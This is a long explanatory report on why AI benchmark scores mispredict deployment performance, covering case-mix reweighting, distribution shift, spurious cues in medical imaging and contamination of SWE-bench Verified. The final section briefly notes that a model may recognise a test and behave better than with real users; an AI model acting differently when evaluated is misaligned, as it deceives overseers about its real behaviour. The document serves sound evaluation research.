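The calculation assumes that accuracy within each type stays the same. Suppose that the clinic's easy cases are a little harder than the benchmark's, and its hard cases much harder, so that accuracy is 90% and 45%. The true score in deployment is then 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 45 = 63%, against a forecast of 74%. Write s for the share of a type and a for the accuracy on it, with B for the benchmark and D for deployment. The gap then splits into two parts:

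deployment gap = Σ (s_D − s_B) × a_B + Σ s_D × (a_D − a_B)

The first sum, from the change of mix, is −14 points, and the second, from changes within types, is −11, for a total of −25. A deployer can calculate the first from the benchmark's breakdown and a count of local cases. The second requires checking the system's answers on those cases, which is a small field study.

The correction is also impossible if nobody recorded the type of each case. Suppose the developer publishes only the overall 88%. The clinic knows that 80% of the test cases were easy and that 40% of its own are, but not how the system did on each type. The system might have got every easy case right and only 40% of the hard ones, in which case it would score 64% in the clinic. Or it might have got 85% of the easy cases and all of the hard ones right, in which case it would score 94%. An overall score of 88% is therefore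 consistent with a clinic score anywhere from 64% to 94%.

Recording a proxy for the type can also be misleading. In a second version of Pearl and Bareinboim's example, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Language skill affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, but it is correlated with age and differs between the two cities. If New Yorkers are the same ages but acquire the skills earlier in life, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers differ in age, the result needs correcting. The data on language skills can look identical in both cases, so the researchers need outside knowledge to choose the right formula. Similarly, a developer might sort recordings by length because long ones in the benchmark tend to be noisy. A clinic with long but quiet consultations would then predict a loss of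 accuracy that doesn't occur.

The system itself can also change the mix of cases. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when the treatment affects z, the weights have to be the shares that would exist under the treatment. Doctors who get a dictation tool might start to use it mainly for complicated consultations. If easy cases then fell to 10% of the total, the score in the example would be 63.5%, and a count of cases made before the tool arrived would not reflect the change.

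### Which sites agree to take part

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) provides an unusually good test of whether reweighting works. Opower, an American company, sent households a two-page letter on behalf of their electricity suppliers, comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and giving tips for saving energy. By February 2013 the company had run 111 randomised trials with 58 suppliers and 8.6 million households. The treatment was almost the same everywhere, which is rare in social policy.

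Allcott used the first ten trials, with about 508,000 households, to predict the results of the next 101. In the first ten, the letters had cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott then used two methods to adjust for household characteristics that affected the response, such as electric heating and house size. One method was a reweighting much like the transport formula. The actual average reduction at the later sites was 1.26%. The reweighted forecast was 0.41 percentage points too high, and the other forecast was 0.66 points too high.

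The second method made the forecast worse than no adjustment. More homes at the later sites had electric heating, and such homes had saved more in the early trials, so the method raised the forecast by about 0.24 points when the true figure had gone down. The predictions for individual sites had no correlation with the results. Across the United States, the errors would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

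Allcott traces much of the error to how sites joined the programme. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers also responded more. Suppliers often began with their heaviest users, who had more to save, and moved to lighter users later. For-profit suppliers mostly waited until others had shown that the programme worked, and their customers responded less. Allcott thinks that starting with the most responsive customers was sensible. But the recorded characteristics of the suppliers explain just under a third of the decline from early to late sites, so even reweighting that accounted for them would have left most of the decline unexplained.

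Other fields have the same problem. Allcott cites two large trials of surgery to clear the neck artery. The trials admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. After they reported good results, use of the operation nearly doubled, and patients at hospitals outside the trials died at significantly higher rates. The US government approached 200 sites to evaluate its job training programme, and 16 agreed to take part.

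These results support Deaton and Cartwright's doubts about repetition, since ten successful trials around the country still gave the wrong forecast. But Allcott's remedy doesn't require knowing the support factors. Researchers who apply a result from one site to another must assume that the same kind of household responds equally at both. If they instead use the average from many sites to predict the average at many others, they need only assume that the differences cancel out, which is plausible if they choose the sites at random. When Allcott simulated this with the 111 trials, a fairly small random sample of sites predicted the overall average better than a larger number of sites taken in the order they had joined.

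Choosing sites at random requires a list of the places where the programme will run, and it gives an average that may be wrong for any one place. Sellers of AI tools could still do this more often. A company that pilots its product at hospitals that volunteer is likely to get keen doctors and good technical staff. It would get a more realistic forecast by drawing hospitals at random from its list of expected customers and working hard to persuade the reluctant ones to take part.

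Allcott also warns against giving up randomised trials to collect weaker evidence from more typical places. In the Opower data, a randomised result from another site predicted the effect at a given site better than a non-randomised estimate from that site did.

### A programme that failed under new management

The Opower letters stayed the same as the programme grew. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a different organisation takes over a programme. Earlier trials had found that children learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, at lower pay than civil servants and without job security. The researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher, one got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, and one got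 a contract teacher through the government on the same terms.

Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools but by only 0.02 in the government's. Schools were randomly assigned to the two organisations, so reweighting by type of school would have predicted no difference between them. Measurable differences between the teachers also explained little of the gap.

Bold and colleagues point to politics and administration, though they call their findings on the causes tentative. During the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Teachers in the government's group may have concluded that their jobs no longer depended on how well they taught. They also waited longer for their pay, and schools with longer delays improved less. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program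 Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, gives the same two explanations, political resistance and weak bureaucratic capacity.

The size of the difference is also less certain than the headline suggests. Pupils in the government's schools happened to have somewhat higher scores before the programme began. Without adjusting for this, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12 standard deviations, which are nearly the same. With the adjustment, the gap is 0.16 with a standard error of about 0.10, significant only at the 10% level. A second method, which compares each school with its own past, gives a slightly larger and clearer gap. Bold and colleagues ran a series of checks and make a good case for adjusting. The study is still best read as fairly strong evidence that the government's version did worse, not as proof that it did nothing.

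The programme did much better in the few schools that combined higher pay for teachers with training for the school's management committee in supervising them. Scores there rose by about 0.4 standard deviations. The government did not adopt these features in its national programme.

The contract on paper was the same in both groups, and an AI model may likewise perform differently from place to place even when the model itself is the same. During a pilot, a vendor's engineers may set up the product, answer questions within the hour and fix problems before anyone complains. When the product reaches several hundred hospitals, this work is left to each hospital's own overworked staff and may not get done. Randomised trials of AI tools have already found different results at different sites, and differences in this kind of support are one plausible reason.

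### Benchmarks as experiments and as forecasts

Mook's defence of artificial settings applies to much AI testing. For example, models can solve some image-based medical datasets without the images. No clinic would ask for a scan to be read without providing it, but the finding is still strong because it tests what those datasets measure. Likewise, a researcher may build a contrived scenario to learn whether a model can ever reveal a patient's data.

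The defence no longer applies once someone uses the score as a forecast. "This model has 5% errors on the benchmark, so expect about 5% in your clinic" is a claim about the clinic, and it requires everything that Mook's experimenters could do without: a known target population, a comparison of the benchmark's mix of cases with the clinic's, and a reason to think that accuracy on each type of case will be the same in the clinic. Often a research team publishes a score to show that a new training method works, and a sales team later quotes it to hospitals as a forecast. The research team's use may be sound, but that doesn't justify the forecast.

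Machine-learning researchers were slow to take up this question. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* called external validity understudied in the field and noted that new methods often disappoint even on datasets similar to the benchmarks in the papers that introduced them. More recently, in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) applied the arguments of Deaton and Cartwright and of Pearl and Bareinboim to AI. They conclude that a successful trial of an AI tool supports only a claim about one combination of model, staff and workflow, measured by one outcome.

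The transport formula needs P\*(z), the mix of cases in deployment, and Mukundan and colleagues argue that nobody has a justified estimate of it for a general chatbot. Assigning a probability to every possible message doesn't ensure that future messages will follow those probabilities. What people type depends on their own choices, the design of the interface and the model's last reply, and nobody can identify the process that will produce future conversations from past ones alone. They conclude that without defensible assumptions, an average benchmark score cannot serve as a guarantee for the intended use. By contrast, the owner of a tool with a bounded workflow, such as one that only drafts notes from consultations in one type of clinic, may well be able to describe and check its mix of cases.

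The argument is convincing about guarantees but less so about estimates. A company with records of last month's conversations has a reasonable basis for predicting next month's, and can measure how quickly the mix changes. Outsiders who see only a benchmark average have no such basis, so the problem is most serious for the people who rely most on published scores. It also gets worse whenever a new version of the model changes what people ask, just as the dictation tool could attract harder consultations.

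Where no single mix is defensible, Mukundan and colleagues suggest testing particular scenarios and analysing a range of plausible environments, which supports narrower claims. The formula is useful here too. In the earlier example, if p is the share of easy cases, the score in deployment is

R_D = 60 + 35p

A developer who doesn't know what p will be can still publish the accuracy on each type of case, and each deployer can then calculate a score using its own value of p. If the share of easy cases might be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the score will be between 67% and 88%. A deployer can plan with that range, provided that the types cover the cases people bring and that accuracy on each type is the same outside the test. The second condition often fails. Image classifiers, for example, have lost accuracy on newly collected pictures of the same kinds of object.

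## Test inputs that differ from the inputs met in use

Engineers usually build a robustness test by altering an existing benchmark's inputs according to a fixed rule. They blur a photograph, add static to a recording or replace a word in a sentence, and then measure how far the system's score falls. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call such changes *synthetic* and contrast them with *natural* distribution shifts, for which researchers collect new inputs and leave them unmodified.

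Synthetic tests take less work to make than natural ones. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) point out in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that people must find and label new pictures for a natural test, while a computer can corrupt pictures that already have labels. ImageNet-C, a well-known example, applies fifteen kinds of noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage to photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark on which systems name the object in a picture. Engineers can also repeat exactly the same amount of noise on any system.

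Natural changes are messier than artificial ones. A photograph from another country may differ in camera, background, angle and the design of the object all at once, and no formula describes the difference. A classifier that handles artificial fog may still fail on photographs of an unfamiliar kitchen. For text, Taori and colleagues cite a study by Belinkov and Bisk that compared artificial one-word substitutions with natural ones and found that robustness to one kind carried over only slightly to the other.

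### The rebuilt ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how classifiers perform under about the mildest natural change possible. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures, by following the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check the labels using the same instructions. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images.

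Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The loss on ImageNet was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, as these five show:

| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
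| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. The first was chance, which could account for only about one point with a test set of this size. The second was that developers had spent years tuning their models to the original test images. If so, recent gains on the old test should have mostly disappeared on the new one, but each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. The remaining explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

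People do about equally well on both sets of images, according to Taori and colleagues. Laugros and colleagues attribute the shift to statistical biases in how the new images were selected, so part of the drop may come from how the set was rebuilt. Still, every model did much worse on inputs from a team that tried hard to copy the benchmark, and the inputs in a clinic or a warehouse will usually resemble the test far less.

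### Effective robustness

A straight line describes the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model with 80% accuracy on the original test should therefore get 88.8 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new one, and a model with 76% should get 64.2%. A developer who raises a model's accuracy on the original test from 76% to 80% can expect about 4.4 more points on the new test without making the model more robust, and readers can mistake that gain for better robustness.

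Taori and colleagues therefore defined *effective robustness* as accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy that the standard test predicts:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Effective robustness is ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁), where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the line fitted to ordinary models, which predicts acc₂ from acc₁. The published fit is slightly curved, but this example uses a straight line. For a model with 80% on the standard test, the line predicts 68.6% on the shifted test, so if the model actually scores 71%, ρ = 71 − 68.6 = 2.4 points. The line predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152, which scores 67.0%, so its effective robustness is only 0.3 points.

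They then evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. Of these, 86 used a method meant to make them robust, such as training on corrupted images. Many of them had high effective robustness to synthetic changes, but this did not reliably predict their effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to make a model fail.

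Training on larger and more varied data helped most with natural shifts, but only a little. In the best case, it reduced the drop on the rebuilt test from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model, trained on 300 million images, had an effective robustness slightly below zero.

Effective robustness can also mislead a deployer. On a test that takes the worst result from neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks scored 6.7 points higher than expected from their standard accuracy. But for one common type of network, the training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points. The models beat the prediction because their lower standard accuracy had made it low. A deployer should ask for accuracy on the shifted test (acc₂) as well as effective robustness (ρ).

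### Choosing better artificial changes

Taori and colleagues left open whether particular synthetic changes might predict natural robustness better than an average over many. Laugros and colleagues took up this question in 2021. They started with 40 corruptions and counted two as overlapping if training a model on one made it more robust to the other. They used these overlaps to sort the corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. They then randomly assembled thousands of small benchmarks and checked how well each predicted 21 models' losses on five natural test sets.

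Benchmarks with corruptions from more categories correlated better with the natural tests. The average correlation was 0.67 for benchmarks with six corruptions from two categories and 0.72 for those with six corruptions from six categories. It rose to 0.75 with three corruptions from each category, compared with 0.70 for ImageNet-C. Among benchmarks with twelve corruptions, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 as the corruptions became less evenly spread across categories.

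These gains are modest, and on the rebuilt ImageNet test ImageNet-C had the higher correlation, 0.86 against 0.79 for the new selections. The 0.86 also seems hard to reconcile with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions and the same natural test. Much of the difference is probably because Laugros and colleagues measured the raw drop in accuracy, which tends to be smaller for models that are better to begin with. They considered their models' standard accuracies comparable, but the models ranged from a small network to a very large one, so differences in general quality may have produced some of the correlation.

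Synthetic tests work best when the deployer knows which change to expect. Laugros and colleagues cite evidence that robustness to artificial blur predicts robustness to real blur well. By the same reasoning, a dictation test with added traffic noise may be informative for a clinic on a busy road. For a clinic that doesn't know what its recordings will be like, a test that includes echo, cheap microphones and overlapping voices would probably be a better guide than one that only adds traffic noise at six volumes.

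### Accuracy on the line

The preserved ranking on the rebuilt ImageNet test was part of a wider pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled both axes, the points fell close to a line on many datasets. The fit, measured by R² (where 1 is perfect), was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, it was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet. The same line fit models that differed in type, amount of training data and length of training.

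Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this might happen. Suppose that a shift weakens the useful signal in every input by a factor α and multiplies the noise by γ. Then, for simple classifiers,

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95% on the standard test gets about 87.5% under the shift, and a model with 85% gets about 76.6%. Both lose a lot, but the formula treats all models alike and so can't change their order.

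This is the best defence of using benchmarks to rank systems. If the line holds, the model that scores best on the test also performs best in use, and an update that raises the score also improves performance in use.

Even where the line fits well, it is of little use for predicting how models with similar scores will compare. Wang and colleagues also found this when they compared APIs with chat windows. The ImageNet line covers models scoring from 21% to 83%, but PNASNet and NASNet, which were 0.4 points apart on the original test, tied on the new one.

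Miller and colleagues also found shifts in which models' accuracy on familiar data had no clear linear relationship with their accuracy on new data. One of these shifts used Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue samples that models sort into those with and without tumour. The samples came from hospitals that stained and scanned them differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from the hospitals that supplied the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

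### A detector that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how a model can do well on a test for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network.

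A detector trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the disease than to a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Much of the detector's AUC of 0.931 came from differences between the hospitals rather than signs of disease in the lungs. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the other X-rays did. A rule that simply rates every Mount Sinai X-ray as riskier than every NIH one therefore gets an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where this rule is useless, the detector's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

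A second network, trained to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital system.

Such a clue is a *misleading cue*, or spurious correlation, which is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection to it. To test whether the detector relied on this one, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

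| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue, the test score rose by 0.16 while the score in Indiana fell by 0.09. A developer who looked only at the test score would have released the detector that scored lowest in Indiana.

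The rise in the first column is well supported, but the fall in the second is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap. Zech and colleagues also couldn't identify every feature that the detector used. Not every detector did worse in Indiana, since those trained at a single hospital did about as well there as at the hospital where they were trained.

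### When better test scores mean worse results

The pneumonia results don't fit the theory behind accuracy on the line, which assumes that a shift has nothing to do with what the models rely on. A simplified example shows when the line breaks. Suppose that the real signs of a disease let a model get 80% of cases right, and that a cue gives the right answer in 95% of benchmark cases. A model decides a share w of cases by the cue and the rest by the real signs. If the cue is right in q% of cases at a new hospital, then

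R_B = 80 + 15w

R_D = 80 + (q − 80)w

where R_B and R_D are accuracy on the benchmark and in deployment, as before.

| Cases decided by the cue | Benchmark | New hospital, q = 85 | New hospital, q = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 83% | 81% | 74% |
| 60% | 89% | 83% | 62% |

If the cue gets only a little worse, the model that relies on it more is still more accurate in both places, and a plot of many such models would show accuracy on the line. Once q falls below 80, the cue is worse than the real signs, and the model that relies on it more becomes the less accurate one. A dataset with a mild shift therefore can't show which model depends on the cue.

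Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues make this argument in general form in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025). They work out the conditions under which a shift can reliably reveal reliance on misleading cues, and show that the two accuracies should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. They conclude that most leading benchmarks for this kind of robustness leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to test, because results on those benchmarks do show this correlation. Stanford HAI's account of the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), says that researchers should prefer benchmarks without this correlation.

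A missing line may mean that a benchmark tests for misleading cues, but a line can also disappear for other reasons. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of 0.44, while adding noise with the same statistical structure as the images gave 0.93.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data are sometimes less accurate on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this reversal on Camelyon17 and, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. On Camelyon17, further training tended to raise accuracy slightly on the familiar hospitals while lowering it at the new one. They think earlier studies missed the reversal by comparing too narrow a range of models. It disappeared when they plotted only their own fully trained models. It was faint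 with ordinary training and became obvious when they added models deliberately trained to rely on different features. The reversal may therefore matter less when choosing between commercial products that developers trained in similar ways.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied datasets on which models with higher standard accuracy also tend to do better on new inputs overall. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, then used a search algorithm to look for a large subset of the new inputs on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse (a correlation of −0.3 or lower).

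| Task | New inputs | Largest subset with a reversal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays: any abnormality | 71,433 | 77% |
| Online comments: toxic or not | 52,823 | 47% |
| Tissue samples: tumour or not, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 30% |
| Tissue samples: tumour or not, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 27% |
| Wildlife in camera-trap pictures | 6,122 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 6% |

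For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full set and −0.60 in the subset. An algorithm that searches for a reversal is likely to find some inputs that produce one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the subsets with one group of models and checking them with another. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero for the inputs that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal. The X-ray subset also made some medical sense. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or certain conditions of the lung lining.

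In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Jarvis that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The table doesn't support a claim that strong, because a correlation of −0.3 is weak and doesn't imply that the best model ranks last. The better X-ray models were also still better on average at the new hospital. A hospital that cares only about its overall error rate could therefore follow the benchmark ranking, but the ranking wouldn't show which patients an update will harm.

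The findings of Miller and colleagues and those of their critics are mostly compatible. Under many natural shifts, models with better test scores also tend to perform better on the shifted data, but the datasets that show this provide little evidence about what happens when a cue the model relies on stops predicting the right answer. The two sides disagree about how often that happens in deployment. Benchmarks can't settle the question, because researchers pick datasets for convenience instead of randomly sampling the places where people use AI.

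### Evidence on newer models

Most of these experiments used models small enough for a university team to train in large numbers. Even in the 2025 study of hidden reversals, the language models dated from 2018 and 2019, the generation from BERT to GPT-2. Today's general-purpose models learn from far larger and more varied data. Varied data helped most in the tests by Taori and colleagues, so newer models may rely less on misleading cues.

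Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on cases where a misleading cue points to the wrong answer. The best model answered 37.9% of them correctly. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since. The result is therefore better evidence that broad training doesn't remove such errors than of how common they are now.

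The mechanism in the pneumonia study also appears in object detection. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) trained detectors on pictures in which a vehicle's colour was a clue to whether it was a bus or a truck. When the link between colour and vehicle type was strengthened from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2% in tests with the same bias, but the detection score for trucks fell by 21% on an unbiased test.

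Text models can rely on shortcuts too. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists rare words among the known shortcuts, along with image backgrounds and clinical habits. It describes reliance on such features as common across machine-learning benchmarks. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues dispute the assumption that testing on unfamiliar datasets will expose these failures in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (2025). They compared the results of such tests with shortcuts that earlier work had documented in question-answering models.

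*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) evaluates methods meant to help multimodal models, which combine inputs such as video and sound, cope with new settings. It reports that earlier evaluations of these methods left out corrupted and missing inputs. A deployed system will eventually meet both, for example when a microphone fails.

### Finding a test for the right cue

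Benchmarks designed to test whether models rely on misleading cues often give conflicting results. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares published results for 22 training methods, most meant to reduce this reliance. The best method on Waterbirds, an image benchmark where the background is a clue to the type of bird, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

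Bell and colleagues argue that some of these benchmarks don't measure reliance on cues at all. A valid one should make ordinary training fail for some groups of inputs, give different methods different scores, and agree with other benchmarks that pose a similar problem. To judge similarity, they train one model normally and another with extra weight on rare combinations, such as a water bird on land, and calculate how much better the second explains the worst-performing group:

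K = log (likelihood under the reweighted model ÷ likelihood under the ordinary model)

A high K means the cue is a large part of what makes the task hard. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32 and NICO++ has −0.47, which helps explain why they rank methods so differently. Bell and colleagues advise calculating K for the local data and trusting the benchmark with the closest K rather than an average over all benchmarks. This is a sensible way to choose a training method, but it requires labelled local cases and a record of the suspected cue.

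A deployer with such cases can also test a finished system without a benchmark, by scoring it only on cases where the cue points to the wrong answer. This can reveal cues that validation at a new hospital would miss. Zech and colleagues and Stanford HAI both describe the risk with detectors for collapsed lung. Many X-rays of the condition show a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it after diagnosis. Because doctors everywhere use these tubes, a detector that only looks for a tube may score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients. A hospital can check for this by scoring the detector only on collapsed lungs without a tube.

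## How developers, attackers and models react to a test

Some gaps between benchmark results and deployment arise because people or models react to the test, unlike the difference between Indiana's and Mount Sinai's X-rays, which nobody planned. Developers tune a system to a benchmark they know, or train it on data that contains the answers. Attackers study a defence and then choose inputs that get past it. A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would with real users. All three reactions tend to make a published score too high.

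### A coding benchmark with public answers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed the bug, and has to write its own fix. Tests that the model hasn't seen then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that remained after software developers had checked 1,699 for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. AI companies soon routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model.

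Brand and Denain reviewed the benchmark SWE-bench Verified for the research group Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025). They inspected 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid, which they considered fairly low. They also reported a high risk of *contamination*, which is when a benchmark's problems or answers get into a model's training data. Half of the problems dated from 2020 or earlier, and five well-known projects supplied more than 80% of them.

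OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) was much more critical. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct fix didn't need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. The 59.4% covers only problems that o3 struggled with, but the 82 faulty problems still make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate.

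Faulty tests normally make scores too low, but they also reward a model for having seen the answer, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate software version that had introduced it. OpenAI doesn't show that memory explains all 31 solutions, but they account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem test, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

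OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and stopped reporting them.

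Epoch AI still runs 484 of the 500 problems, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The page also describes a simpler form of leakage, in which a model could look up the human fix online or in the project's later history. To prevent this, Epoch AI cuts off network access during the test and deletes that history.

### How many points come from memory

The audit shows that models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect by disguising the problems. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what the program does. For example, a component called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite.

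| Model | Original | Disguised | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini's larger drop isn't comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2 points.

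Memory isn't the only possible explanation, because code in which "Query" has become "Ledger" may just be harder for any programmer to follow. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 problems that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, so the model could not have trained on them. It solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise, which weakly supports the memory explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes when the problems were disguised. The same proportional loss on the new problems would have been only four or five of its 19 successes, and chance could have masked a difference that small. The check also covered only one model. Memory probably accounts for part of the 6 to 14 points, but nobody has shown that it accounts for all of them.

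Tuning to a known test doesn't always do this much damage. Researchers had worked with the same ImageNet test pictures for years, but Recht and colleagues found that their gains still carried over to new ones. A likely reason is that the classifiers learned from a separate set of training pictures, while language models learn from huge collections of public text and code, which can include SWE-bench's public answers.

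Developers can also tune the software that gives a model tools for searching and editing files. Brand and Denain report that a version of DeepSeek's R1 solved 33% of the problems with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with different tools. A company that uses the same model with its own tools can't assume that the model will reach the higher figure.

### Fresh and private problems

Using problems that no model has seen is the obvious remedy, but the new problems can be faulty too. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after an audit of that benchmark's 731 public problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' pass rate on these problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Engineers judged 249 of the problems (34.1%) broken, and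 a separate review with AI agents found 200 (27.4%) broken. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass.

Fresh problems therefore have to be checked as well as collected, and they stay fresh only until the next models train on them. There are also fewer of them. The 110 new problems that Chen and colleagues used were a whole month's edition of a regularly updated benchmark. A score near 50% on 110 problems has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, which is too wide to separate most competing models.

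Another option is to keep the problems secret. OpenAI points to its GDPval benchmark, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, an approach OpenAI calls resource-intensive. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Epoch AI could inspect the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified only because they were public.

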